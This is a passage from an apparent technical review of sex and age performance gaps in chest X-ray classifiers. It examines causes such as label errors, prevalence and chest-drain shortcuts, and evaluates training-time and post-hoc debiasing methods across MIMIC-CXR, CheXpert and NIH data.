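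| Dataset | Models with a significant sex difference in FPR |
|---|---|
| MIMIC-CXR | 93 of 117 |
| CheXpert | 55 of 117 |
| PadChest | 46 of 54 |
| VinDr-CXR (Vietnam) | 36 of 90 |
| NIH | 0 of 54 |

The null result for AUC does not rule out small sex differences. In a typical model, the average difference had to reach about 0.035 to count as significant.

Other results for the NIH dataset conflict. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports better performance for men than for women on CheXpert, NIH and PadChest, and the best AUC at ages 40 to 64. *CLARiTy* (2025), which presents a new classifier, found an AUC difference between the sexes of at most 0.003 on the official NIH test set. This is much smaller than the 0.190 in *CheXclusion*, partly because *CLARiTy* averages over diseases before comparing the sexes, so gaps in opposite directions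 cancel, while *CheXclusion* averages the sizes of the gaps.

The age results for NIH differ too. In *CLARiTy*, patients under 40 had the lowest AUC, at 0.749 for the lower-resolution version, compared with 0.805 at ages 40 to 59. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that ages 20 to 40 most often had a favourable true-positive rate. Both can be true, because a classifier that flags many young patients will catch more of their disease even if it is poor at ranking those with disease above those without.

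### Too few images of one group

The simplest explanation is that a network learns less about patients who are rare in its training data. Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues (2020) tested this in *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* by varying the share of women in the training data. Every training set drawn from NIH had 48,568 images, and the male and female sets had the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits, then confirmed the pattern on CheXpert and with two other network designs.

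Networks trained only on men had a lower AUC on women than networks trained only on women, and the reverse held for men. A 25/75 split still significantly reduced performance on the underrepresented sex. Networks trained on balanced data, however, did about as well on each sex as networks trained only on that sex.

This shows that severe imbalance causes a gap, but the three American collections are all at least 40% female. Women account for almost exactly half of the images in PadChest, yet *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* found better results for men there as well.

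Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reran the experiment with one image per patient, because some NIH patients have as many as 184 images. They trained a separate ResNet-50 for each disease on 0%, 50% or 100% women. For most combinations of disease and dataset, the networks did not always perform better on whichever sex dominated the training data, so representation alone does not explain the gaps. On NIH, men had the better AUC for pneumothorax even when the network trained only on women.

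Representation looks more plausible as a cause of the age gaps. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues checked whether a group's true-positive rate was higher for diseases where the group made up more of the cases. Only 6 of 33 correlations were significant after correction for multiple testing, but five of those six concerned age bands, and none concerned sex. These correlations can't separate the effect of representation from that of prevalence, because a disease that is common in older patients gives the network more older cases to learn from and can also lead the network to score older patients higher.

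### Anatomy

Breast tissue can leave the lungs behind it underexposed, so it is a plausible cause of the sex gap. To test this, Weng and colleagues cropped out the lower two-fifths of every image, leaving only the area above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap did not close.

The cropping result is weak evidence on its own, because cropping also removes part of the lungs and leaves other differences between male and female chests visible. Comparing datasets gives stronger evidence. For pneumothorax, classifiers performed better for men on NIH and for women on CheXpert. When Weng and colleagues trained on one dataset and tested on the other, a large gap appeared only in tests on NIH, whichever dataset the network had trained on. Female anatomy is the same in both datasets, so something about the NIH images or labels must contribute to the gap.

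Yang and colleagues also compared CheXzero with three radiologists on 666 CheXpert images. The radiologists had much smaller gaps in missed disease for pleural effusion, lung opacity and an enlarged cardiomediastinum (the central part of the chest). If women's images were simply harder to read, the radiologists should have struggled with them too. Three readers is a small sample, but their results support the same conclusion as the cropping test.

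### Prevalence and the dispute over test data

Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argued that the 2021 study could not show that its classifiers were biased. Their main objection is that the study applied one threshold to groups in the test data that differ in age and in how often they are ill. In CheXpert, 7% of white women over 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 15% of those under 40.

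A short calculation shows what follows. Suppose an image contains evidence that is five times as likely in a healthy patient as in a sick one. Multiplying the prior odds by five gives

- white women over 40: 0.07/0.93 × 5 = 0.38, or a 27% chance of no finding;
- white women under 40: 0.15/0.85 × 5 = 0.88, or a 47% chance.

With a threshold of 0.4, a network that can infer age from the image would classify the younger woman as healthy and the older one as ill even if their X-rays showed equally strong evidence of disease. It would miss more disease in younger women than in older women and raise fewer false alarms among them.

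The 2021 study found this inverse pattern. Groups with more missed disease had fewer false alarms, and the team took this as a sign of selective underdiagnosis, since random errors would have raised both rates. But differences in disease prevalence between groups would also produce this pattern. Such differences also fit another of the study's results, that the classifier's "healthy" labels were more often correct for women than for men, and for younger patients than for older ones.

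Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2021), in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in image-based models for disease detection*, tested whether the make-up of the test set explained gaps between racial groups. They resampled the test images so that the groups had similar ages and disease rates. With the threshold set to give an overall false-positive rate of 0.20, resampling lowered the "No Finding" false-positive rate for Black patients on MIMIC-CXR from 0.25 to 0.21, so the make-up of the test set explained most of the excess over the overall rate. A gap for pleural effusion remained after resampling.

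The resampling did not balance the sexes, so it provides little evidence about the sex gap. Women had a rate of 0.21 and men 0.19 both before and after resampling. On CheXpert both sexes had a rate of 0.20, which suggests that the sex gap there is small or depends on the choice of patients and threshold. The 2026 audit compared women and men of similar age whose images had the same view. The sex difference in false-positive rate remained significant in at least 101 of 117 models, so age and view do not explain it, though differences in disease prevalence within groups of similar age and the same view still might.

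Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) raised a related objection in *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. According to *Diagnosis* (Lee, 2022), a news item in The Pathologist, the original team conceded several points in reply, including the effect of prevalence and the difficulty of working with biased data, but maintained that the datasets contain biases that developers must address before clinical use. The 2021 study had already argued that a higher rate of missed disease disadvantages a group even when lower prevalence causes it. That is compatible with the critics' point, since even the best possible predictor can miss more disease in one group at a shared threshold.

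### Wrong labels

Bernhardt and colleagues also object that an audit can make a biased classifier look fair, and a fair one look biased, if the test labels contain the same errors as the training labels. Suppose that radiologists overlooked disease in 10 of 100 sick women and recorded them as healthy. A classifier that repeated those errors would match every label, while one that detected disease in all 100 women would appear to produce 10 false positives.

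The labels contain errors. Bernhardt and colleagues cite the CheXpert team's comparison of its labels with radiologists' annotations, which gave an F1 score of 0.76 for "No Finding". Weng and colleagues note that labelling software can interpret "no change from previous" as "no finding" when the patient is still ill. They also found that AUC rose considerably when they chose, for each patient, an image labelled with the disease if there was one, rather than a random image. They interpret this as evidence that some images are wrongly labelled healthy, especially in NIH. However, their selection also removes images taken before a patient fell ill or after recovery, which may be hard to classify even with correct labels.

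Label errors create a gap between groups mainly when they are more common in one group. There is some evidence of this for age, as Zhang and colleagues found the "No Finding" label least accurate in their oldest patients. For sex, the evidence above shows that errors exist, but not that women's labels are worse than men's.

### Chest drains

Doctors often treat pneumothorax by inserting a drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. Many X-rays labelled as pneumothorax therefore show a drain, and a network can learn to recognise the drain instead of the collapsed lung. A feature like this, which predicts the label in the training data without being a sign of the disease, is called a shortcut. This shortcut fails on untreated patients, who most need the diagnosis.

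Sourget and colleagues tested for it on NIH images, using drain annotations from a dataset called NEATX. They compared two test groups, one in which every patient with pneumothorax had a drain and one in which none did. They rescaled AUPRC so that chance scores 0 and perfection scores 1, with p as the share of diseased images:

Adjusted AUPRC = 1 − log(AUPRC) / log(p)

Five of the six models scored between 0.09 and 0.30 higher on the group with drains. The exception was CXR-CLIP, which performed near chance overall. Some of the difference could reflect severity, if the drained cases were easier to see, but the paper cites earlier studies of convolutional networks that found the same pattern.

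The shortcut can produce a sex gap even if the network doesn't use sex. Suppose a classifier detects 90% of pneumothoraces with a drain and 60% of those without, and that drains appear in 60% of men's pneumothorax images and 40% of women's. The true-positive rate is then 78% for men and 72% for women. Different drain rates at different hospitals might help explain why the pneumothorax gap reverses between NIH and CheXpert. This is a conjecture, since Sourget and colleagues measured sex and age gaps on MIMIC-CXR and the drain effect on NIH.

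### Why the cause decides the remedy

Each cause calls for a different repair, and a method aimed at the wrong one may do nothing or hide the problem.

| Cause | What can repair it | What leaves it in place |
|---|---|---|
| Too few images of a group | More images, resampling, reweighting | Changing the threshold, which cannot improve the ranking |
| Different prevalence | Reweighting, thresholds set by group | More images with the same prevalence |
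| Labels wrong more often in one group | Relabelling the images | Balancing the groups |
| Chest drains | Training and testing with drains accounted for | Removing information about sex |

Balancing the data cannot correct wrong labels because it repeats them. If one in ten sick women is labelled "healthy", doubling the number of women's images leaves the proportion at one in ten. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy, and possibly the only one. But it is expensive, and the test images must be relabelled as well as the training images, or nobody can tell whether it worked.

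Removing information about sex also fails to stop a network from using drains as a shortcut, but for a different reason. In the example above, an adversarial method could make sex impossible to predict from the network's features and still leave the network able to recognise a drain, because a drain is only weak evidence of a patient's sex. Such methods make more sense where the network uses age or sex itself as a shortcut. The training experiments in the next section show that classifiers do this too.

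The cause of the sex gap in detecting pneumothorax, the finding used in the later comparison of nine debiasing methods, is still unknown. Weng and colleagues conclude only that it lies more in the datasets than in biology. A correction that favours women might narrow the gap on NIH, where classifiers perform better on men, but widen it on CheXpert, where they already perform better on women.

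## Experiments with methods applied during training

Methods applied during training are meant to prevent performance gaps between groups, and only the people who build a classifier can use them. In the two largest benchmarks, none of these methods reliably beat ordinary training or simple balancing of the groups. Smaller studies report narrower gaps by sex or age, but much of the narrowing came from worse performance in the group that had been doing better.

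### Reweighting and balanced sampling

The baseline's loss is a plain average over the n training images, so each group counts in proportion to its size. Group reweighting cancels this by multiplying the loss of every image in group g by

w_g = n / (G × n_g)

where G is the number of groups and n_g is the number of images in group g. Each group then contributes the same total weight. Balanced sampling has the same effect on average but leaves the loss alone. It draws images from small groups more often, or discards images from large ones.

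The effect of reweighting depends on how the groups are defined. In MIMIC-CXR, the weights are 1.05 for women and 0.96 for men, so reweighting by sex does almost nothing. With five age bands, each image from the only about 310 NIH patients over 80 gets a weight of about 20, which in effect trains the network on the same people repeatedly. It may memorise them instead of learning what disease looks like at that age.

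Balancing by group alone also leaves the prevalence of disease within each group unchanged. If disease is more common in older patients, age still helps the network predict it. Some studies therefore balance by group and label together, so that a batch contains equal numbers of diseased women, healthy women, diseased men and healthy men. Sex is then uncorrelated with disease in the training batches, but the network's scores become miscalibrated. If the true prevalence is 10%, an image with no evidence either way should score 0.1, but a network trained on half-diseased batches would give it 0.5.

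### Fairness penalties

A fairness penalty adds a second term to the loss:

L = average loss + λ × D

D measures how much the groups' scores differ, and λ sets how much that counts. With λ = 0, the method reduces to ordinary training. To pursue equalised odds, D compares each group with the whole population, separately for diseased patients (y = 1) and healthy ones (y = 0):

D = Σ_y Σ_g distance(scores in group g with label y, scores of everyone with label y)

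Zhang and colleagues tested two distances. MeanMatch uses the difference between the average scores. MMDMatch uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares entire distributions. Let s and s′ be random scores from one set, t and t′ random scores from the other, and k a similarity function that is largest when two scores are equal. Then

MMD² = E[k(s, s′)] + E[k(t, t′)] − 2 E[k(s, t)]

This is zero when the two distributions match. A third method, FairALM, treats fairness as a constraint and adjusts the penalty's strength during training according to how much the network violates that constraint.

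Like any parity constraint, D does not determine the level at which the groups are equal, and it is zero even if the network gives every patient the same score. Only the average loss keeps the scores useful, and it has less relative weight as λ grows.

### Adversarial training with gradient reversal

The second network in adversarial training, the adversary, works from the features that the feature extractor produces. With sex as the attribute, each training step goes as follows:

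1. The extractor turns a batch of images into features.
2. The classification head predicts disease from the features and the adversary predicts sex, which gives the losses L_disease and L_sex.
3. The head and the adversary each adjust their own weights to lower their own loss.
4. The extractor adjusts its weights to lower L_disease − λ L_sex, so it improves when the adversary does badly.

A gradient-reversal layer between the extractor and the adversary lets the two train against each other in a single training step. The layer leaves the features unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. If the extractor removes all information about sex, the adversary can only guess, and L_sex settles at log 2 (about 0.69) in a batch with equal numbers of women and men.

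If a classifier's features contain no information about sex, neither do its scores. The scores then satisfy demographic parity, which conflicts with accurate diagnosis when disease prevalence differs between the sexes. A conditional adversary avoids this conflict by taking the true label into account, so the feature extractor has to remove information about sex only among patients with the same disease status. Zhang and colleagues tested this version, which is designed to achieve equalised odds.

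### GroupDRO

GroupDRO replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group, max_g L_g. It keeps a weight q_g for each group and updates the weights after every batch:

q_g ← q_g × exp(η L_g), rescaled so that the weights sum to 1

The network then minimises Σ_g q_g L_g. Suppose two groups start with equal weights, their losses stay at 0.5 and 0.3, and η is 0.1. Each batch multiplies the ratio of the first group's weight to the second's by exp(0.1 × 0.2), or about 1.02. After 100 batches the first group has 88% of the weight.

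The group with the highest loss does not always have the lowest AUC. In MIMIC-CXR, 63% of images from patients aged 18 to 40 have the "No Finding" label, compared with 23% from patients over 80. A network that predicted only these rates would have a loss of 0.66 on the youngest patients and 0.54 on the oldest, because a label is harder to predict when its frequency is near 50%. GroupDRO would therefore start by giving more weight to the youngest patients, although Zhang and colleagues found much lower AUCs in older patients.

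The experiments below use these methods to train a whole network. Later sections cover fine-tuning with the same weights and penalties, and compare full retraining with replacing only the head.

### Nine methods on MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert

Zhang and colleagues compared ordinary training with nine alternatives. The two simple ones were balanced sampling and a separate model for each group. Four others, the conditional adversary, MeanMatch, MMDMatch and FairALM, were aimed at equalised odds. The last three were GroupDRO, Just Train Twice and ARL, in which an adversary gives more weight to images with a high loss without using group labels.

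They trained DenseNet-121 networks to detect "No Finding", pneumothorax and fracture, one label at a time, with groups defined by sex, race or four age bands. They set aside a sixth of each dataset for testing and divided the rest into five folds, training five models for every setting. For the penalties, they tried 13 values of λ between 0.1 and 100. For each method, they chose the setting with the highest worst-group AUC on validation data and compared it with balanced sampling.

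No method significantly outperformed balanced sampling on any measure. GroupDRO did not significantly improve results for the worst-performing group, although it is designed to. Just Train Twice and ARL seemed to produce worse models with poorer calibration. Balanced sampling sometimes outperformed ordinary training, mostly on AUC.

The four equalised-odds methods did not appear to close the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates either, because models were selected by worst-group AUC. A strong penalty lowers worst-group AUC, so this rule keeps models with a weak one. Zhang and colleagues also plotted the results of the adversary, MeanMatch and MMDMatch against the penalty strength λ for "No Finding" on MIMIC-CXR. At high values of λ, the gaps in recall and specificity fell to zero, but AUC fell sharply and calibration worsened. No value of λ improved any performance measure for any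 group, and any gain in recall came with a loss of specificity.

This is the clearest case of levelling down in the literature on chest X-rays. Levelling down usually harms only the better-served groups, but here performance fell for the worse-served groups too. The plotted gaps were between ethnic groups, not sexes or age bands. The mechanism does not depend on the attribute, but the loss in performance from closing a gap might, since the size of the original gap and the difference in prevalence vary from one attribute to another.

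### MEDFAIR and the limits of a rank test

Zong and colleagues asked whether any method is better across datasets. They trained more than 7,000 models with ordinary training and ten alternatives. The alternatives included resampling, GroupDRO, three adversarial methods and two methods that try to separate disease features from group features. Only two of the ten datasets, CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR, contain chest X-rays. The others contain lung CT scans and images of the skin, eyes, heart and brain.

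For each combination of dataset and sensitive attribute, the study ranked the 11 methods from best to worst, then averaged the ranks. It used a Friedman test to check whether the average ranks differed by more than chance would produce, and a Nemenyi test to identify which pairs of methods differed. No method was significantly better than ordinary training on worst-group AUC, the AUC gap or overall AUC. The same was true when models were trained on one dataset and tested on another, with CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR as the two datasets. Some methods that ranked above ordinary training on the original dataset ranked below it on the new one.

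SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps and does not use the sensitive attribute, ranked best for worst-group and overall AUC. It tended to help every group, but Zong and colleagues observed that methods of this kind can also widen the gap between groups, because the better-served group may gain more. They suggest judging diagnostic tools by their performance on the worst-served group, and using equality between groups as the criterion only for decisions where one patient's gain is another's loss, such as allocating intensive-care beds.

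This rank test can miss real improvements. With the benchmark's 20 combinations of dataset and attribute, the average ranks of two methods must differ by about 3.4 places out of 11 to count as significant. A method that was usually slightly better than ordinary training would not meet that threshold. Only six of the 20 combinations concern chest X-rays, so the test could also miss a method that worked only on X-rays. The result therefore rules out only a large and general advantage, which many of the original papers had suggested.

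How developers choose among trained models made a clearer difference. Zong and colleagues compared selection rules using ordinary training alone. One rule chose the model with the best overall result. Another considered only models where no group could do better without another doing worse, and chose the one with the best worst-group AUC. This second rule ranked significantly better for worst-group AUC, with an average rank of about 1.5 out of 3 against 2.5 for the first, and did not significantly reduce overall AUC. Developers can apply it without changing the training, as long as the validation data record sex and age.

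Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, reached similar conclusions after tuning the baseline more thoroughly. Both of their medical datasets contain skin images, so the results apply only indirectly to X-rays. GroupDRO raised the worst group's AUC from 88.4% to 90.1% on the dataset grouped by skin type but lowered it from 84.7% to 84.0% on the one grouped by age. In another case of levelling down, a fairness penalty cut the AUC gap between age groups from 4.1 to 3.1 points but lowered the worst group's AUC by 2.1 points. Only random augmentation, which randomly alters the training images and ignores group membership, met their no-harm standard on all seven datasets.

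### Shortcuts, and fairness in a new hospital

In *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) examined whether classifiers use age and sex as shortcuts. They trained 3,456 models on MIMIC-CXR, one for each combination of four labels ("No Finding", effusion, pneumothorax and cardiomegaly), four attributes, six training methods, 12 settings and three random seeds. The training methods were ordinary training, resampling, GroupDRO, an adversary, a conditional adversary and a moving average of the weights.

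The researchers measured how much information about age or sex a trained network's features contain by freezing its feature extractor, training a new head to predict the attribute, and computing that head's AUC. They then compared the AUC with the fairness gap, which is the difference between groups in the rate of missed disease. For age, the gaps between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80 reached 30 percentage points.

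| Label and attribute | Correlation between encoding and gap |
|---|---|
| No Finding, age | 0.82 |
| Cardiomegaly, age | 0.81 |
| Pneumothorax, sex | 0.59 |

Models that encoded more about a patient's age or sex had larger gaps between groups. Differences in encoding account for about two-thirds of the variation in the gap across models for cardiomegaly and age, and about one-third for pneumothorax and sex. This is good evidence, but not proof, that shortcuts contribute to the gaps. As Yang and colleagues note, a network can encode age without using it to predict disease. Some training methods also change both the encoding and the gap, which would produce a correlation even if the encoding did not cause the gap.

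On held-out MIMIC-CXR images, the rate of missed cardiomegaly differed by about 20 percentage points between the youngest and oldest patients after ordinary training. Several methods, including GroupDRO and adversarial training, could close this gap while keeping AUC and worst-group AUC similar. Resampling narrowed it only in some cases.

This result is compatible with the two benchmarks because the studies used different measures and compared different sets of models. Zong and colleagues looked at AUC, while Yang and colleagues looked at error rates, which can change even when AUC does not. Yang and colleagues also plotted the best trade-offs that any setting achieved, whereas the benchmarks compared one selected setting per method. A large search will usually find some models with small gaps. The fairer models also had drawbacks that AUC does not show. For "No Finding", models with smaller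 gaps in missed disease had larger gaps in calibration (a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.73 for sex), as well as lower average precision and F1 scores.

Fairness did not reliably carry over to other hospitals. Yang and colleagues tested the same models on other chest X-ray datasets. Models that did well on AUC on MIMIC-CXR also did well on it elsewhere, for every combination of label and attribute. The correlation between the fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR and the gap elsewhere ranged from 0.98 (effusion by age) to −0.50 (pneumothorax by sex and race together). It was negative in five of the 16 combinations and positive but below 0.5 in another three, so in half of them a small gap on MIMIC-CXR was a poor or misleading guide to the gap elsewhere.

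A likely reason is that age and sex predict disease differently in different places. Zhang and colleagues found that pneumothorax is 44% more common in men's images than in women's in MIMIC-CXR, which comes from Boston, but only 9% more common in CheXpert, which comes from Stanford. A network that uses sex to make predictions will have learned the Boston difference if it was trained there. A developer can tune it until its errors balance in Boston, but they may not balance at Stanford, where the difference is smaller. A network that doesn't use sex avoids this particular problem.

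Yang and colleagues found that models that encoded less demographic information were often the fairest in new settings. Having the smallest fairness gap on MIMIC-CXR was a less dependable guide. A developer who expects other hospitals to use a classifier should therefore prefer, among models of similar accuracy, the one whose features reveal least about age and sex. Developers can check this using only their own images, but the classifier still needs testing at the new hospital because the pattern may not hold for every model.

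### Contrastive pretraining on NIH

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Fairness of Automated Chest X-ray Diagnosis by Contrastive Learning*, tried to shape the features before the network learned to diagnose. They took each image i in a batch as an anchor and compared it with two kinds of image. The positives p had the same label but came from the other group, and the negatives had a different label but came from the same group. For a diseased man, the positives are diseased women and the negatives are healthy men. Training raises the ratio

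exp(zᵢ · z_p / τ) / Σₙ exp(zᵢ · zₙ / τ)

where z is an image's feature vector, the sum runs over the negatives n, and τ is a constant set to 0.05. The effect is to pull diseased women and diseased men together in the feature space and to push diseased and healthy men apart. After ten passes of this, they attached an ordinary classification head and trained the network for one more pass to separate images with any abnormality from those with none.

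The fairness measure, the marginal AUC, compares the diseased patients of one group with the healthy patients of all groups. The table shows results on the official NIH test set of 25,596 images. "Ordinary contrastive" means the same type of pretraining without the group rule.

| | Baseline | Balanced sampling | Adversary | Ordinary contrastive | Fair contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC, under 60 | 0.7467 | 0.7348 | 0.7185 | 0.7413 | 0.7369 |
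| AUC, 60 and over | 0.6945 | 0.6883 | 0.6656 | 0.6922 | 0.6943 |
| AUC gap by age | 0.0512 | 0.0465 | 0.0529 | 0.0491 | 0.0427 |
| TPR gap by age | 0.0986 | 0.0730 | 0.1111 | 0.1027 | 0.1246 |
| FPR gap by age | 0.0049 | 0.0115 | 0.0065 | 0.0166 | 0.0221 |
| AUC gap by sex | 0.0090 | 0.0142 | 0.0267 | 0.0135 | 0.0053 |

The new method cut the age gap in AUC from 0.0512 to 0.0427. (The two baseline AUCs differ by 0.0522, so the published 0.0512 may be a misprint.) The gap narrowed only because AUC fell by 0.0098 for patients under 60; it did not rise for those over 60. The differences in true-positive and false-positive rates between the age groups both grew, so the classifier became less fair by age under any version of the equalised-odds gap. Balanced sampling narrowed the AUC gap in a worse way, by lowering AUC in both age groups, but it did reduce the difference in true-positive rates.

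Men's AUC rose by 0.0038 and women's fell by 0.0082, so women's AUC went from slightly higher than men's to slightly lower.

Lin and colleagues report p-values below 0.0001, but these overstate the certainty because the t-test treated each of 200 resamples of the test set as a separate observation. Taking more resamples would lower the p-values even if the number of patients stayed the same.

The age results on MIMIC-CXR images were almost the opposite. AUC was higher with the new method than with the baseline in both age groups, by 0.056 for patients under 60 and 0.049 for older patients. Because the younger group gained more, the gap widened from 0.063 to 0.071. The method succeeded on NIH and failed on MIMIC-CXR if judged by the gap, but the reverse is true if judged by worst-group AUC. Worst-group AUC is the better guide here, since the method would give both age groups more accurate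 results on MIMIC-CXR.

### Editing age and sex out of the training images

An attribute neutraliser alters X-rays so that a network trained on them has less demographic information to learn from. Hu and colleagues proposed the approach in 2024. *Hybrid Vision-Transformer—GAN Attribute Neutralizer for Mitigating Bias in Chest X-Ray Diagnosis* (Solomon, Alsahag and Mohammadi Ziabari, 2026) tested a new version on NIH images.

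The neutraliser has an encoder, which compresses the image, and a decoder, which rebuilds it with a chosen value for sex or age. A setting α controls the edit. At 0 the image stays as it was, at 1 a woman's X-ray should look like a man's, and at 0.5 it should look like neither. The neutraliser trains on a loss with three parts:

L = 100 × reconstruction loss + 10 × attribute loss + realism loss

The first part keeps the edited image close to the original, the second makes the attribute match the chosen value, and the third penalises images that a second network can recognise as edited. Solomon and colleagues replaced the original design's convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, a network that relates every patch of an image to every other patch.

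At α = 0.5, a separate network's AUC for recognising sex fell from 0.997 to 0.832, and for age from 0.941 to 0.801. Much of the information about sex and age therefore remained after the edit. A convolutional neutraliser trained for comparison removed almost none of it.

They then trained classifiers for 15 labels and compared six approaches. Two were forms of mixup, which trains on blends of images, or of their features, from different groups. The values below are medians over the 15 labels.

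| | Worst-group AUC, age | AUC gap, age | Worst-group AUC, sex | AUC gap, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 0.731 | 0.052 | 0.760 | 0.031 |
| Balanced sampling | 0.737 | 0.049 | 0.749 | 0.030 |
| Transformer neutraliser | 0.698 | 0.053 | 0.746 | 0.026 |
| Mixup of images | 0.609 | 0.026 | 0.628 | 0.036 |
| Mixup of features | 0.638 | 0.043 | 0.711 | 0.031 |
| Convolutional neutraliser | 0.490 | 0.019 | 0.486 | 0.022 |

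The 15 labels and two attributes gave 30 tasks. A Friedman test showed no significant difference among the six approaches in the spread of AUC between groups (p = 0.32). The transformer neutraliser slightly narrowed the sex gap and left the age gap unchanged, but worst-group AUC fell for both attributes. The null result is less solid than 30 tasks would suggest, because the tasks share the same images and the neutraliser was run with only one random seed.

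The convolutional neutraliser had the smallest age and sex gaps only because its classifier performed at chance. Mixup of images halved the age gap, but worst-group AUC fell by 0.12. Shorter training may explain part of that drop, since the mixup models made half as many passes through the training data as the baseline.

Hu and colleagues reported far better results with a convolutional neutraliser on the same dataset, with a worst-group AUC of 0.776 and a gap of 0.006 for sex. Solomon and colleagues kept the design and most of the settings but could not reproduce these results. Until someone does, the earlier figures are weak grounds for adopting the method.

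### Balanced sampling combined with an adversary

Haupt, Jolkver and Schwerk (2026), in *Explainable AI for chest radiographs*, combined two methods to reduce the sex gap in detecting pneumonia. They used 26,684 NIH images with expert-verified pneumonia labels, which removes some of the label problems described earlier. Each training batch held equal numbers of women and men with and without pneumonia. An adversary with a gradient-reversal layer was trained to predict sex from the last features before the head. Its strength λ rose from 0 to 0.45 over the first ten passes of fine-tuning, so that the network could learn something about pneumonia before it was strongly penalized for encoding sex.

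For each sex, the test set had 250 patients with pneumonia and 250 without. Scores are averages over five random seeds, and both sexes share one threshold.

| | Baseline, men | Baseline, women | Debiased, men | Debiased, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.882 | 0.837 | 0.878 | 0.851 |
| Pneumonia detected (of 250) | 205 | 200 | 215 | 201 |
| False alarms (of 250) | 55 | 73 | 63 | 69 |

The gaps follow from these counts.

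| | Baseline | Debiased |
|---|---|---|
| AUC gap | 0.045 | 0.026 |
| Equal-opportunity gap | 0.020 | 0.056 |
| False-positive-rate gap | 0.073 | 0.025 |
| Equalised-odds gap, maximum | 0.073 | 0.056 |
| Demographic-parity gap | 0.026 | 0.016 |

Every gap narrowed except the difference in detected disease, which matters most for a triage tool and almost tripled. Detection improved for both sexes, but the gap grew because ten more men received a correct diagnosis and only one more woman did.

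Debiasing narrowed the false-alarm gap mainly by levelling down, that is, by raising the number of false alarms in men. Women had 18 more false alarms than men before debiasing and six more after it. Of that reduction of 12, four came from fewer false alarms in women and eight from additional false alarms in men. The change in the AUC gap is a better result, since it came mostly from a rise in women's AUC.

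All of these changes are small for a test set of this size. The 95% interval for the AUC gap was 0.002 to 0.091 before debiasing and −0.018 to 0.069 after it, so the two overlap heavily. When Haupt and colleagues tested the parts separately, the AUC gap was 0.027 with balanced sampling alone and 0.003 with the adversary alone. The adversary alone gave a smaller gap than the combination, but the interval around that gap extends about 0.05 in either direction, which is too wide to rank the three versions.

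In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the adversary had the opposite effect and tripled the sex gap in AUC. Both teams used NIH images, but one looked for pneumonia, where men had the higher baseline AUC, and the other looked for any abnormality, where women did. An adversary that narrows the sex gap for one finding may therefore widen it for another, even on X-rays from the same hospital.

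## Experiments that fine-tune, prune or adjust a trained classifier

A hospital that buys a trained classifier usually cannot retrain it from scratch, but it may be able to correct it with a few thousand of its own labelled images. On chest X-rays, post-hoc methods have closed a small sex gap in detected disease while lowering balanced accuracy by about 0.01. They have been less effective on larger gaps, and the studies rarely report AUC, demographic parity and equalised odds together.

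*Intra-Processing Methods for Debiasing Neural Networks* (Savani, White and Govindarajulu, 2020) first described this setting. Marcinkevičs and colleagues applied the idea to chest X-rays. They considered a network that one centre trains and several others use, each with different patients and fairness requirements, so the developer cannot know in advance which gap between groups to prevent.

### A stand-in for the gap

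A tiny change in the weights usually moves no score across the threshold, so a fairness gap gives gradient descent no direction to follow. Marcinkevičs and colleagues therefore replace each decision with the score itself. Their stand-in for the demographic-parity gap is

D = m₀ − m₁

where m₀ and m₁ are the average scores in the two groups. The stand-in for the equal-opportunity gap is the same difference, with the averages taken over diseased patients only. Both change smoothly with the weights.

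Each stand-in is proportional to a covariance. If p is the share of images from group 1, the covariance between group membership A and the score s is

Cov(A, s) = E[A s] − E[A] E[s] = p m₁ − p [p m₁ + (1 − p) m₀] = −p(1 − p) D

Bringing D to zero therefore removes any linear relationship between the score and an attribute such as sex, but it does not guarantee equal decisions. Suppose every diseased man scores 0.6, while half of the diseased women score 0.9 and half score 0.3. Both groups average 0.6, so D is zero. At a threshold of 0.5, the classifier finds all of the diseased men but only half of the diseased women. For this reason, the two methods below use D only to choose a direction, and measure the real gap after every step.

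### Bias gradient descent/ascent

The simpler method fine-tunes the network with D as the loss:

1. Measure the real gap on the debiasing set and note its sign.
2. Take a batch of images and change every weight θ by a small step: θ ← θ − sign(gap) × η × ∇D.
3. Choose the threshold again, to maximise balanced accuracy on the debiasing set.
4. Measure the real gap and the balanced accuracy, and save the weights.
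5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for a few passes through the data, then keep the saved version with the smallest gap among those whose balanced accuracy is above a preset floor.

The name refers to both descent and ascent because the update is descent when the gap starts positive and ascent when it starts negative. The direction never changes, so the gap can pass through zero and grow with the opposite sign, which makes step 5 essential.

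Unlike the fairness penalties used during training, this loss has no term for diagnosing disease correctly. The method instead protects accuracy with a small step size (η was 0.00001 for the sex experiments), a limit of ten passes, and the floor. For sex, the floor was 0.75, close to the baseline's 0.77.

### Pruning units by their influence on the gap

The second method switches off parts of the network. In a convolutional layer, a unit is the output of one filter at one position in the image. VGG-16, one of the two networks in the experiments, has about 13.5 million of them. The influence of unit j is the average derivative of the stand-in with respect to the unit's input signal z_j:

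S_j = (1/N) Σᵢ ∂D/∂z_j(xᵢ)

A large positive S_j means that raising the unit's signal would raise D. If the gap is positive, the method switches off the units with the largest S_j. If it is negative, the method switches off those with the most negative S_j. Removing some units changes the effect of the rest, so the method recalculates every influence before repeating the step. In the X-ray experiments, each round removed 1,500 units. Among the versions above the accuracy floor, the method again chooses the one with the smallest real gap. For sex, the floor was a looser 0.65.

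### The rival methods

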